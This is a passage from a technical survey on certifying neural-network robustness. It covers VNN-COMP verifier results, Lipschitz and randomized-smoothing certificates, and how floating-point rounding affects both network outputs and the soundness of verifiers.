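The winner searches for the best α in its linear relaxation and combines this with branch and bound on graphics processors. Vibecheck uses similar techniques, and its developers had an AI coding assistant write it in two months.

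SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program, looks for a counterexample with a standard attack and then tries to prove there is none using linear relaxation without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. Counterexamples are often easy to find, and most of the extra work in a good verifier goes into proving that none exist.

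The winner's 94% depends heavily on the choice of problems. The participants vote on which benchmarks to include, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24. In the transformer benchmark, that team had removed most problems that were easy to prove or attack. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many ordinary photographs a verifier could certify for an ordinary network.

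The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 18 of the 3,373 problems involved it. The residual networks for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and the aircraft networks have about 13,000.

Nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems in advance, so the organisers score proofs and counterexamples differently. A program that claims a counterexample has to supply the input, and the organisers run the network on it, allowing for small rounding errors. They penalise a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample. One benchmark addresses this by hiding counterexamples where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require every program to supply a proof that others can check.

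### Certified and ordinary accuracy

Certified accuracy counts a test image only if the model labels it correctly and has a certificate for it. The table gives the results for the largest LipNeXt model on each dataset, with ordinary accuracy for comparison. The radii are ℓ2 distances. Some models were also trained on artificially generated images.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
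|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100, with generated images | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, without the generated images, the model has a certificate at 36/255 for 86% of the images it labels correctly, and at 108/255 for about half of them. Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet model for a radius of 1. It certified 22.4% of the images, against 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network, but training for the larger radius lowered its ordinary accuracy by 16 percentage points, to 41.0%.

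The same trade-off appears between designs. The older network AOL certified 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at 108/255, more than LipNeXt did without generated images, but its ordinary accuracy was only 71.6%.

Larger models helped, but not by much. The ImageNet model in the table has two billion parameters. An earlier network with 86 million parameters certified 40.7% at the same radius after training on generated images, only half a percentage point less.

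Branch and bound gives comparable figures for perturbation sets that limit the change to each pixel value. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed one VNN-COMP benchmark, trained classifiers for it to be easy to certify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
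| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The wider network looks less robust at 2/255, but its undecided images could account for the whole difference. Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the model, and a slow verifier lowers it. Across all six networks in this benchmark, 2,994 images reached the time limit without an answer, which adds up to nearly 35 days of running time.

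Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier achieved 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about twice the certified accuracy in the table. Undiscovered attacks may account for some of the difference, but the models also differ. Training for certificates, which lowered ordinary accuracy to 57%, restricts a network much more than training against known attacks.

### How large the certified changes are

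An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 allows one colour value of one pixel to change by 36 of the 255 brightness steps if nothing else changes. If the change is spread evenly over all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, each value can change by 36/√3072, or about 0.65 of a step, which is too little for an ordinary image file to record. A radius of 108/255, spread the same way, allows each value to change by less than two steps.

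Moving the grey stripe in the earlier 10-by-10 image by one pixel was an ℓ2 change of 3.58, more than eight times the largest radius in the LipNeXt table. The altered photographs in Sharif and colleagues' ℓ2 study had changed by 6, yet people labelled one set of them almost as well as unaltered ones. Many changes that make no difference to people are therefore far outside the certified region.

The certificates cover some real uncertainty, such as rounding error in a CIFAR-10 photograph. Rounding changes each of the photograph's 3,072 colour values by at most half a step of 1/255, so the total ℓ2 error is at most 0.5 × √3072, or about 28 steps. A certificate at radius 36/255, or 36 steps, therefore covers any rounding error.

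Rounding can move a larger image farther, so the same radius may no longer cover the error. An ImageNet photograph at its usual size has 150,528 colour values, and rounding typically moves it by about 112 steps and can move it by up to 194. The radius of 36/255, which is 36 steps, is smaller than the typical error, but the radius of 1, which is 255 steps, covers even the largest.

An ℓ∞ limit of 1/255 lets every colour value move by up to one brightness step, and a limit of 8/255 by up to eight. An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of about 111/255 to cover every CIFAR-10 image that the 2/255 ℓ∞ limit allows. LipNeXt, without generated images, certifies 43% of the test images at the slightly smaller radius of 108/255, while branch and bound certifies 66% under the 2/255 limit. The ℓ2 certificate also covers many images that the ℓ∞ limit excludes, such as one with a single colour value changed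 by 100 steps.

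## What does a certificate obtained from random noise prove?

Bound propagation and Lipschitz certificates depend on the details of a network's layers, so they work best for small or specially built networks. Randomized smoothing only requires running the network, which can have any size or design. It builds a new classifier from that network and certifies the new one. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the radius formula that most later versions use.

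Let h be the existing model, called the base model. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise to the input and returns the label that h gives most often:

g(x) = the label c with the largest probability P( h(x + ε) = c ), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise changes each colour value independently, with standard deviation σ. At σ = 0.5, it moves an ImageNet photograph of 150,528 colour values by an ℓ2 distance of about 194. The changes smoothing can certify at this noise level are about a hundred times smaller.

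### From a probability to a radius

Suppose h returns "cat" for a fraction p of the noisy copies of x, where p is more than half. Moving the input from x to x + δ shifts every noisy copy by δ. The smoothed classifier still returns "cat" if h returns "cat" for more than half of the shifted copies.

Nothing else is known about h, so the proof must consider the worst base model consistent with p. That model returns "cat" on a region that contains a fraction p of the old cloud and as little as possible of the new one. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, shows that this region consists of the points where the old cloud is densest relative to the new one. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, the density ratio depends only on position along the direction of δ, so the worst region has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

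Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. To contain a fraction p of the old cloud, the region must extend a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) beyond x. Moving the cloud towards the boundary by ‖δ‖ leaves the fraction

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This is more than half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. The radius falls to 0.64 at p = 0.9 and to 0.13 at p = 0.6. A lower bound on p also gives a valid radius.

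If there are more than two labels, the general formula uses a lower bound p_A for the top label and an upper bound p_B for the runner-up:

R = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ].

Cohen and colleagues also prove that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a radius larger than R, because the worst-case model changes its answer just beyond R.

Smoothing is closely related to the Lipschitz certificates above. Two other papers from 2019 showed that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, even if the base model's output changes abruptly.

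### Estimating the probability by sampling

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues' program therefore runs h on 100 noisy copies to guess the top label, then on 100,000 new copies to find a lower bound on that label's probability. It sets p_B to 1 − p_A and abstains if the lower bound is 1/2 or less.

This simplification can lose certificates. If three labels have probabilities of 45%, 30% and 25%, the program abstains because none reaches 50%, even though the general formula would give a radius of 0.10 at σ = 0.5.

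The number of samples also limits the radius. If all n copies get the same label, the best lower bound on p with failure probability α is α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this is about 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed 3.81σ, even if h returns the same label everywhere. Raising the limit to 5σ would take about 24 million samples.

The failure probability covers only the chance that the random samples are misleading. For each image, the program has at most a 0.1% chance of reporting a false certificate. In a test on 10,000 images, that allows up to ten false certificates on average. If a certificate is true, no change within the radius alters the label, so the 0.1% is not the share of small changes that can alter it.

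The smoothed classifier's prediction is also an estimate, made by a second program that takes fewer samples and abstains unless the top label is clearly ahead of the runner-up. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make it abstain more often by moving an input almost to the edge of its certified radius, where the top label may have barely more than half the probability. The program may therefore give a user no answer even when the label that g would return is certified.

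### Which classifier the certificate covers

The earlier one-dimensional model shows how the smoothed classifier can differ from the base model. The base model returns 1 for inputs from 0.10 to 0.12 and for inputs of 0.53 or more. It returns 0 for all other inputs, including negative ones. The right answer is 1 for inputs of 0.5 or more. Let σ be 0.05.

At 0.11 the base model wrongly returns 1. Only 16% of the noisy copies fall between 0.10 and 0.12, so the smoothed classifier returns 0, with a certified radius of 0.05. That certificate is valid, but it covers only the smoothed classifier, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to use that classifier's answers.

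Smoothing removed a mistake here, but it would have removed a correct answer if inputs from 0.10 to 0.12 really belonged to class 1.

At 0.51 the smoothed classifier returns 0 because 66% of the noisy copies fall below 0.53, but the right answer is 1. The certified radius is 0.02. Like the earlier certificates, this one proves that the output stays the same within the radius, not that it is correct. To certify correctness as well, a method would need access to the right answer when the model runs, and Brau and colleagues write that "no current paradigm comes close".

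### What the noise costs

More noise allows larger certified radii but makes images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers had an ordinary accuracy of 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. The best certified accuracy was 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. Their summary lists 19% for radius 2 at σ = 0.5, but 100,000 samples at that noise level can certify a radius of at most 1.91, so the 19% probably belongs to σ = 1.

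The base model also has to learn from noisy images. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, smoothed CIFAR-10 networks with σ = 0.5. The program returned the right label for 63.4% of images when the network had trained with noise and 8.4% when it had not. In principle the formula applies to any model, but one trained only on clean images will rarely get a useful certificate.

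Certification is also slow. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and certifying an ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Making a prediction for an ImageNet image from 100 samples took 0.15 seconds.

### Why limits on each pixel are harder

Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 ball of radius R around an image. The ball certifies an ℓ∞ limit of r only if it contains a box whose corners are r√d from the image, where d is the number of colour values. The certified ℓ∞ radius is therefore R/√d.

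For R = 1.16, this is about 5.4 brightness steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10 but three-quarters of a step on ImageNet. Certifying eight steps on ImageNet with p = 0.99 would require a σ of 5.2, which is over five times the brightness range, and no classifier could recognise much in an image with that much noise.

Changing the type of noise does not help much. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) considered noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each colour value. Their proof uses a base model whose output depends only on the sum of all d values. Raising each value by r raises the sum by rd, but the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d, because independent errors partly cancel. Changing each value by a few times σ/√d is therefore enough to alter the label. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5,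 raising every value by 0.003 moves the sum by 2.33 standard deviations, which is the limit for p = 0.99. In this case, their general bound limits the radius for other independent noise to about three times the Gaussian radius.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) extends the limit to any noise distribution, even one that varies with the input, assuming only that distant inputs remain distinguishable after smoothing. The ℓ∞ radius of any method that uses only the label probabilities must shrink at least as fast as 1/√d.

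They suggest two ways around this result. One is to collect more information about the base model, but an existing algorithm that does so is 100 times slower. The other is to look for schemes designed for many labels, since their theorem concerns only two. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) takes another approach for ℓ2 changes, smoothing in a lower-dimensional space and deriving a radius for the full image.

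Different noise can work better for other metrics. Under ℓ1, the sum of the sizes of all the changes, Yang and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at radius 1 with uniform noise, compared with 40% for an earlier method that used Laplace noise.

### Certified accuracies reported in 2026

The table combines results from Lin and colleagues with results from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026). All results are for σ = 0.5 and show the percentage of images reported as both correct and certified at each ℓ2 radius. The base networks differ, so gaps of a few points between the two papers mean little.

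| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1 | ImageNet, 0.25 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing | 51.8 | 41.4 | 21.8 | 52.7 | 45.4 | 34.6 |
| Smoothed ensemble | 60.1 | 48.4 | 29.5 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 39.6 |
| Dual smoothing | 62.1 | 48.7 | 24.5 | 58.2 | 49.6 | 35.6 |
| HyCAS | 65.3 | 54.8 | 36.8 | 60.6 | 53.9 | 41.1 |
| UCAN | 80.6 | 78.4 | 74.0 | 62.0 | 58.9 | 50.1 |
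| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | 83.4 | 81.1 | 75.2 | 62.5 | 58.2 | 46.5 |

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks before the program counts labels. UCAN uses asymmetric noise, so its radii do not follow directly from the formula above, which assumes equal noise in every direction.

Standard smoothing certifies more ImageNet images at radius 1 than the deterministic LipNeXt network of Hu and colleagues, which certifies 22.4%. But LipNeXt's certificates have no sampling error, and each takes one run of the network instead of 100,000.

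### Do the improved methods keep the guarantee?

One improvement is to have a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic pictures, remove the noise from each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The formula holds for any base model, including one that is itself random, so the denoiser and the classifier can together serve as h. The guarantee holds as long as every sampled run includes both. This reduces the need to train the classifier on noise, but each of the thousands of runs takes longer.

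Better statistics can also save time without weakening the proof. Lin and colleagues tested a method by Voracek (2024) that still samples from the real base model but uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that remain valid however often a program checks them during sampling. The method certified 22.0% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1, about the same as standard smoothing, and took 1.2 seconds per image instead of 9.8.

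Lin and colleagues' Laplace-Bridged Smoothing takes 0.7 seconds. It runs the network once and uses the network's slopes to approximate how noise would change the scores. From this it constructs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities. It draws 100,000 samples from that distribution, counts how often each label has the highest probability, and puts the resulting lower bound into Cohen and colleagues' formula. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, this reduced the time for one network from 691 seconds to 1.4.

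Lin and colleagues describe the certificates as formally valid, but the confidence bound covers only the draws from the Dirichlet distribution, not how well that distribution matches the labels the network would give to noisy images. They prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the one obtained from Gaussian scores when the scores vary little. That theorem doesn't cover the error from treating the network as linear, and the reported radius isn't reduced to account for either error. The linear approximation assumes small noise, but noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 28, and the largest possible distance between two such images is 55.

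The results in Laplace-Bridged Smoothing suggest that its approximation fails. At radius 0, a certificate requires only that more than half of the noisy copies get the same label. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, the approximation indicated a majority for the correct label on 85.4% of images, while direct sampling found one on 8.4%. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because 100,000 samples determine a probability near one half to within about half a percentage point. On ImageNet the figures were 67.0% and 0.4%.

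Lin and colleagues present this gap as an advantage of their method, but a more likely explanation is that the method does not measure the smoothed classifier. The formula also does not certify the approximation as a classifier in its own right, because the Neyman–Pearson argument compares the same base model under two shifted clouds of noise, whereas Laplace-Bridged Smoothing makes a new approximation at every input. Its figures in the table are therefore estimates, not certified accuracies in the usual sense.

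HyCAS, the method of Dhar and colleagues, combines input noise with random components inside a network whose Lipschitz constant is supposed to be at most 2. The radius of its margin certificate is one quarter of the gap between the top two average scores. With σ = 0.25, Dhar and colleagues report certificates at radius 2 for 8.5% of CIFAR-10 images. Input noise alone can certify a radius of at most 0.95 at that noise level with 100,000 samples, so these certificates presumably depend on the Lipschitz bound.

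Dhar and colleagues argue that each block of the network has a constant of at most 2 and that a stack of blocks does too. The second claim does not follow from the first, because the constants of successive blocks can multiply. Ten such blocks could have a constant of 1,024, which would make the valid radius 512 times smaller than the one reported. The margin certificates are unproved unless a separate argument shows that the constants cannot compound this way.

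Dhar and colleagues also probably understate standard smoothing's results on ImageNet, which makes HyCAS's advantage there look larger than it is. With σ = 0.5, they list standard smoothing at 36.8% for radius 0.5 and zero for radius 1, but Cohen and colleagues reported 37% at radius 1 with the same noise in 2019. The baseline figures match the 2019 results if every radius is doubled, so the columns were probably misaligned.

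## Is a network's computed output the exact output of a nearby network?

Bound propagation and Lipschitz certificates prove statements about the exact value of a network's formula. A computer evaluates that formula with a limited number of digits, so its output is close to the exact value but rarely equal to it. If the reference function is the same network evaluated without rounding, we can ask, as Wilkinson did about elimination, which nearby problem the computed output solves exactly. Beuzeville and colleagues answer by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers set during training.

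### Rounding in a single unit

A floating-point number is the computer's version of scientific notation, with a fixed number of significant binary digits and a power of two. When the result of an operation has too many digits, the computer rounds it to a number that fits. Apart from results too large or too small for the format,

computed result = exact result × (1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u.

The unit round-off u depends on the format.

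| Format | Unit round-off u | Number of terms n at which nu reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Double precision (64 bits) | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 9 × 10¹⁵ |
| Single precision (32 bits) | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 16,777,216 |
| FP16 (16 bits) | 0.00049 | 2,048 |
| BF16 (16 bits) | 0.0039 | 256 |
| FP8, E4M3 version (8 bits) | 0.0625 | 16 |

Suppose a unit has weights 0.333 and 0.777 and inputs 2.22 and 1.11, and the machine keeps three significant decimal digits, so u is 0.5%. The machine rounds the products, 0.73926 and 0.86247, to 0.739 and 0.862. It then rounds their sum, 1.601, to 1.60, while the exact value for the original numbers is 1.60173. Lowering both weights by about 0.108% would make 1.60 the exact output. If the inputs may change too, lowering all four numbers by about 0.054% is enough.

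Beuzeville and colleagues use this more generous definition. Let m(A, x) be the exact output of the network with weights A on input x. The backward error of a computed output ŷ is the smallest ε for which

ŷ = m(A + ΔA, x + Δx), with |ΔA| ≤ ε|A| and |Δx| ≤ ε|x|.

This is a componentwise measure, so a weight of zero has to stay zero.

In a sum of n products, each term goes through at most n roundings, one for its multiplication and the rest for the additions. The computed sum is therefore exact for weights that differ from the stored ones by a relative amount of at most

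γₙ = nu / (1 − nu).

For 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, the bound is 0.0047% in single precision. The formula requires nu to be less than 1. A sum of this length doesn't meet that condition in BF16, so the formula provides no guarantee there.

### From one layer to many

When programs run in sequence, there may be no change to the original input that accounts for the errors of all of them. Networks avoid this problem if the weights may change. No two layers share a weight, so each layer's rounding errors can be treated as changes to its own weights. The computed output is then the exact output of a network with slightly different weights, given the original input.

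Each layer's bound depends on that layer's width and activation function, so adding layers doesn't loosen it. The forward error can still grow with depth, because the condition number of the whole network can grow.

The nearby network generally differs from input to input, because different inputs cause different rounding errors. It may also have a different structure from the original network. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at many positions in an image. In the analysis, this layer is a large table of weights, mostly zeros, in which the copies of a weight can change independently. The changed layer need not be convolutional, just as the nearby law of motion for the charged particle was not a magnetic force.

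### Activation functions

After the sum s, a unit applies its activation function φ, and rounding there gives φ(s)(1 + δ) with |δ| ≤ ℓu. The constant ℓ depends on the software, and Beuzeville and colleagues found it to be 2 for the function tanh on their system. To count this error as a change to the weights, they ask how far s would have to move to produce the same output. For small errors, the answer is a relative change of about δ/κ, where κ is the condition number of φ at s. The bound for the layer becomes roughly

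(n + ℓ/κ)u.

A low condition number increases the bound here, although it usually helps. Where a function is flat, even a small change in its output requires a large change in its input. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and flattens out at both ends. At s = 1 its condition number is 0.55, so the activation adds the equivalent of about four rounding errors. At s = 5 the condition number is 0.0009 and the activation adds about 2,200, nearly three times as many as a sum of 784 terms adds.

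In single precision, tanh of any number above about 9 rounds to exactly 1. No finite number has a tanh of 1, so no change to the weights can make this output exact. The rounding is harmless in itself, since the forward error is below 0.00001%. Mixed backward–forward stability avoids this problem by also allowing a tiny change in the output.

### When rounding errors cancel

The bound γₙ assumes that every rounding error pushes in the same direction. If the errors have mean zero and earlier errors don't affect the mean of later ones, they partly cancel, and the total behaves more like a random walk. Beuzeville and colleagues prove that n can then be replaced by λ√n, where a larger λ makes the bound more likely to hold. For one sum, the probability is at least

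1 − 2 exp(−λ²/2).

Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, satisfies these assumptions. Ordinary rounding always picks the nearest representable number, so for ordinary hardware the assumptions are only a model.

The experiments use λ = 1, for which the formula gives a probability of at least −21%, which guarantees nothing. The resulting curve therefore shows the typical size of the errors, not a limit on them. The largest network in the experiments has 897,000 weights, and the theorem's failure probability grows in proportion to that number. Getting the failure probability below 1% takes a λ of about 6.2, which gives 173 rounding errors for a sum of 784 terms, still less than a quarter of the worst case.

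If the weights are independent and average zero, a further theorem gives a bound for the sum that does not depend on n. The bound is a constant times u, and Beuzeville and colleagues estimate the constant at about 2.5. This estimate assumes that no weight is more than two standard deviations from zero, but about 5% of normally distributed weights fall outside that range.

### Measuring the backward error

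The exact backward error is too hard to compute, as it was for adversarial attacks, so Beuzeville and colleagues measure a linearised version. It uses the same kind of straight-line approximation, but the table of slopes, J, now covers the weights as well as the inputs:

ŷ − y = J × (changes to the weights and inputs).

Many combinations of changes satisfy this equation, since a network has far more weights than outputs. An optimisation program finds the combination whose largest relative change is smallest. With a single output, that largest change equals the relative forward error divided by the condition number. In the three-digit example, a 1% increase in all four numbers raises the output by about 2%, so the condition number is 2. Dividing the relative forward error of 0.108% by 2 gives the 0.054% found above.

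This calculation needs the exact output y, which Beuzeville and colleagues approximate in double precision. Measuring the backward error is therefore no easier than measuring the forward error, unlike for the square root of 2. The backward error is useful here because it helps separate the two sources of error, as in Wilkinson's work.

Two networks were trained to about 90% accuracy on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Throughout training, their single-precision outputs for ten test images were compared with the bounds. The table gives the bounds for a layer with 784 inputs, leaving out the activation function.

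| Assumption about rounding | Bound in rounding errors | Relative change to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 784 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Errors partly cancel, λ = 1 | 28 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Errors partly cancel and weights average zero | about 2.5 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The square-root bound still overestimated the measured errors for the trained networks, and the bound for zero-average weights came much closer. The square-root bound followed the measured errors almost exactly on random one-layer networks with only positive weights and inputs, where the terms of a sum cannot cancel.

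The convolutional network's backward error was about ten times lower than the fully connected network's, but their forward errors were about the same size. The convolutional network's condition number was therefore about ten times larger.

### What a small value shows

A small backward error shows that the arithmetic is sound, because rounding has changed the output no more than a tiny change to the weights would have. A user has little reason to object to such a change, because training starts from random weights and another run would have produced quite different ones. Many users also store weights in 8 bits, which can change each weight by several percent.

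A small backward error doesn't show that the network's answer is correct. The trained networks mislabelled about one picture in ten, and nearly all of those mistakes would remain in exact arithmetic. The random networks, which were untrained, also had small backward errors.

Engineers can use the expected size of rounding errors to find bugs in software. When many processors share the training of a large model, the results never exactly match those of a single machine, so the effect of a bug can be mistaken for rounding error. *TTrace* (2025) slightly perturbs the inputs to estimate how much of the difference rounding should cause. A much larger difference suggests a bug. In its tests on transformers, the rounding errors stayed near the precision of the number format, and longer input sequences didn't increase them.

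### Where lower precision does the most damage

Lower precision saves time and energy, so designers want to know which calculations can tolerate it. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (El arar, Filip and colleagues, 2025) uses the forward error to address this question. The error in each unit is proportional to the product of the condition numbers of the sum and the activation function. The condition number of a sum is large when its terms nearly cancel. For example, if the terms are 5 and −4.9, a 1% change in the first changes the sum by 50%.

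El arar and colleagues compute a whole layer in FP8, use the results to estimate the condition numbers, and recompute only the sensitive units in FP16. They tested this method on networks with three to eight layers that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. With ReLU, between 77% and 90% of the condition numbers were zero, because ReLU outputs zero for a negative sum of any size. Recomputing roughly a fifth of the units matched the accuracy of using FP16 throughout. If FP8 takes half as long as FP16, the method takes about 70% as long as using FP16 throughout. This saving is theoretical, since they simulated the FP8 arithmetic and calculated the time from that assumption.

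With tanh the gains were smaller. Recomputing 30% of the units would cut the cost by 20%, but it didn't fully restore the accuracy.

Where an activation function is flat, Beuzeville and colleagues recommend more precision in evaluating the function, while El arar and colleagues use less in computing the sum passed to it. When that sum is 5, an error of 1% in it changes tanh by only 0.0009%, so the sum can be imprecise. But rounding tanh itself can erase the small difference between its value and 1, and no modest change to the weights can account for that.

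Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, derive worst-case forward error bounds for transformers, the networks behind most language models. They analyse each component in turn:

- **Normalisation.** Transformers repeatedly rescale lists of numbers to a standard size. LayerNorm subtracts the average first, while the newer RMSNorm doesn't. For the list (1000, 1001, 1002) the subtraction leaves (−1, 0, 1), and the condition number is about 1,200, compared with 1 for RMSNorm. Neither is less sensitive by every measure, but only RMSNorm has a small forward error whatever the list contains.
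- **Softmax.** This function turns scores into probabilities. Programs usually subtract the largest score first to avoid numbers too big to store, and this makes the calculation at most four times as sensitive.
- **Attention.** Near a given input, Budzinskiy and colleagues find a bound on its Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with the length of the text.

For the complete transformer, the bound depends on the size of the weights and the growth rate of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. In experiments with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, scaling down the weights that feed this total left the relative rounding error about the same unless the scaling changed how the total grew. The analysis leaves out several common features, including the cache that stores earlier calculations while a model generates text.

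### Certificates for a network that nobody runs

A certificate for the exact network doesn't automatically cover the program that people run. Researchers have known this since at least 2020, when Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used floating-point errors to find wrong answers from networks that a verifier had declared robust. In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors inside the verifier. Some verifiers can "prove" false statements because the optimisation software they rely on makes rounding errors.

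A sound bound-propagation verifier accounts for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the exact value always lies between them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that the value the deployed program computes can still lie outside those bounds.

A verifier's bounds can be wrong for a running program because the order of addition changes the computed result. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, and subtracting 16,777,216 then leaves 0. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives the correct answer, 1. A verifier that subtracts first gets a lower and an upper bound of 1, which is right for the exact sum but wrong for a program that adds the 1 first and outputs 0. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of images processed together, and on some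 hardware it varies from run to run.

To test verifiers, Szász and colleagues altered a digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on details such as the order and precision of the arithmetic. With the same weights, software and graphics processor, one altered network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in batches of ten and 0.11% one at a time. They ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on several altered networks. All ten configurations detected the easiest case, in which the verifiers' usual order of calculation already covered the bad output. Four detected a harder case, but none detected the hardest one or a network whose output depended on the precision of the arithmetic. The eight verifiers included β-CROWN, an earlier method that the winner of VNN-COMP 2026 builds on.

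These results come from deliberately altered networks, so they don't show how often ordinary certificates fail. In the hardest case, the bad behaviour appeared in none of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried. They still count this case as a failure, because a proof should cover every environment in which the network might run.

Backward error analysis doesn't reveal the problem either. The computed sum of 0 would be exact if each of the three numbers changed by about 3 × 10⁻⁸ in relative terms, half a rounding error, so the arithmetic is excellent by that standard. But the condition number of the sum is about 34 million, so the forward error is 100%. An attacker who wants rounding to change a network's answers needs badly conditioned calculations, which can give wrong results even when the arithmetic is done well.

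The bounds of Beuzeville and colleagues suggest a cautious remedy. A computed sum of n products is exact for weights within γₙ of the stored ones, whatever order the program adds them in. A certificate that held for all those weights, with a further allowance for the activation functions, would therefore cover every order of summation. In single precision the extra margin would be small for most networks, but in FP8 the bound is already useless for a sum of 16 terms. The certificate also wouldn't cover fast matrix multiplication methods, such as Strassen's, that combine entries before multiplying them.

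Szász and colleagues offer no general solution. They expect a practical verifier will have to make strong assumptions about where the network runs. If the order of operations is fixed and known, interval bounds that follow the same order and precision cover the deployed program.

### One image, several labels

Rounding can also change the answer of an unmodified network. Möller and colleagues compared six linear algebra libraries in pairs, starting from up to 1,024 test images per pair and searching for images on which the two libraries produced conflicting predictions. The images they found were valid 8-bit pictures, so the search couldn't rely on changes too small for an image file to store.

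| Data | Pairs of processor-based libraries | Pairs with Nvidia's graphics library |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 16–22% | 17–24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9–18% | 95–96% |
| ImageNet | 27–44% | 100% |

These percentages measure how often the search succeeded, not how often ordinary photographs receive two labels. The graphics library differed most on the networks with convolutional layers, which it computes with separate code. None of the libraries is faulty, because the standard they follow allows any algorithm whose results are "close enough" to those of textbook methods.

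An image of this kind lies almost exactly on the boundary between two labels. If each library's scores are exact for a network very close to the stored one, we can't use the backward errors to choose between the labels. The two-equation system had the same difficulty. In exact arithmetic, the stored network scores one label higher, but by less than the rounding error.

### Why VNN-COMP stopped accepting nearby counterexamples

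Verification competitions face the same problem when they check counterexamples. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted a counterexample that broke the specification's constraints by no more than a small tolerance, but the organisers changed the rule in 2026. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance on the inputs changes what is being verified, because a property can hold throughout the stated region and fail just outside it. One program could then prove the property while another reported a counterexample, and both would count as correct.

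For example, the small network from the section on certificates has the score 2x₂ − 0.7 around (1, 0.5), and it answers "yes" if the score is positive. Suppose each input may change by up to 0.14998, so that x₂ is at least 0.35002. The lowest score in the region is then 0.00004, so the answer is always "yes". At x₂ = 0.34998 the score is −0.00004 and the answer is "no", but that input is outside the region. It would have counted as a counterexample with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, but it doesn't under the 2026 rule.

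A numerical analyst would normally accept an answer that is exact for a problem 0.00004 away, because the data are usually uncertain. Here, though, the region is part of the question, and the specification defines its edge exactly.

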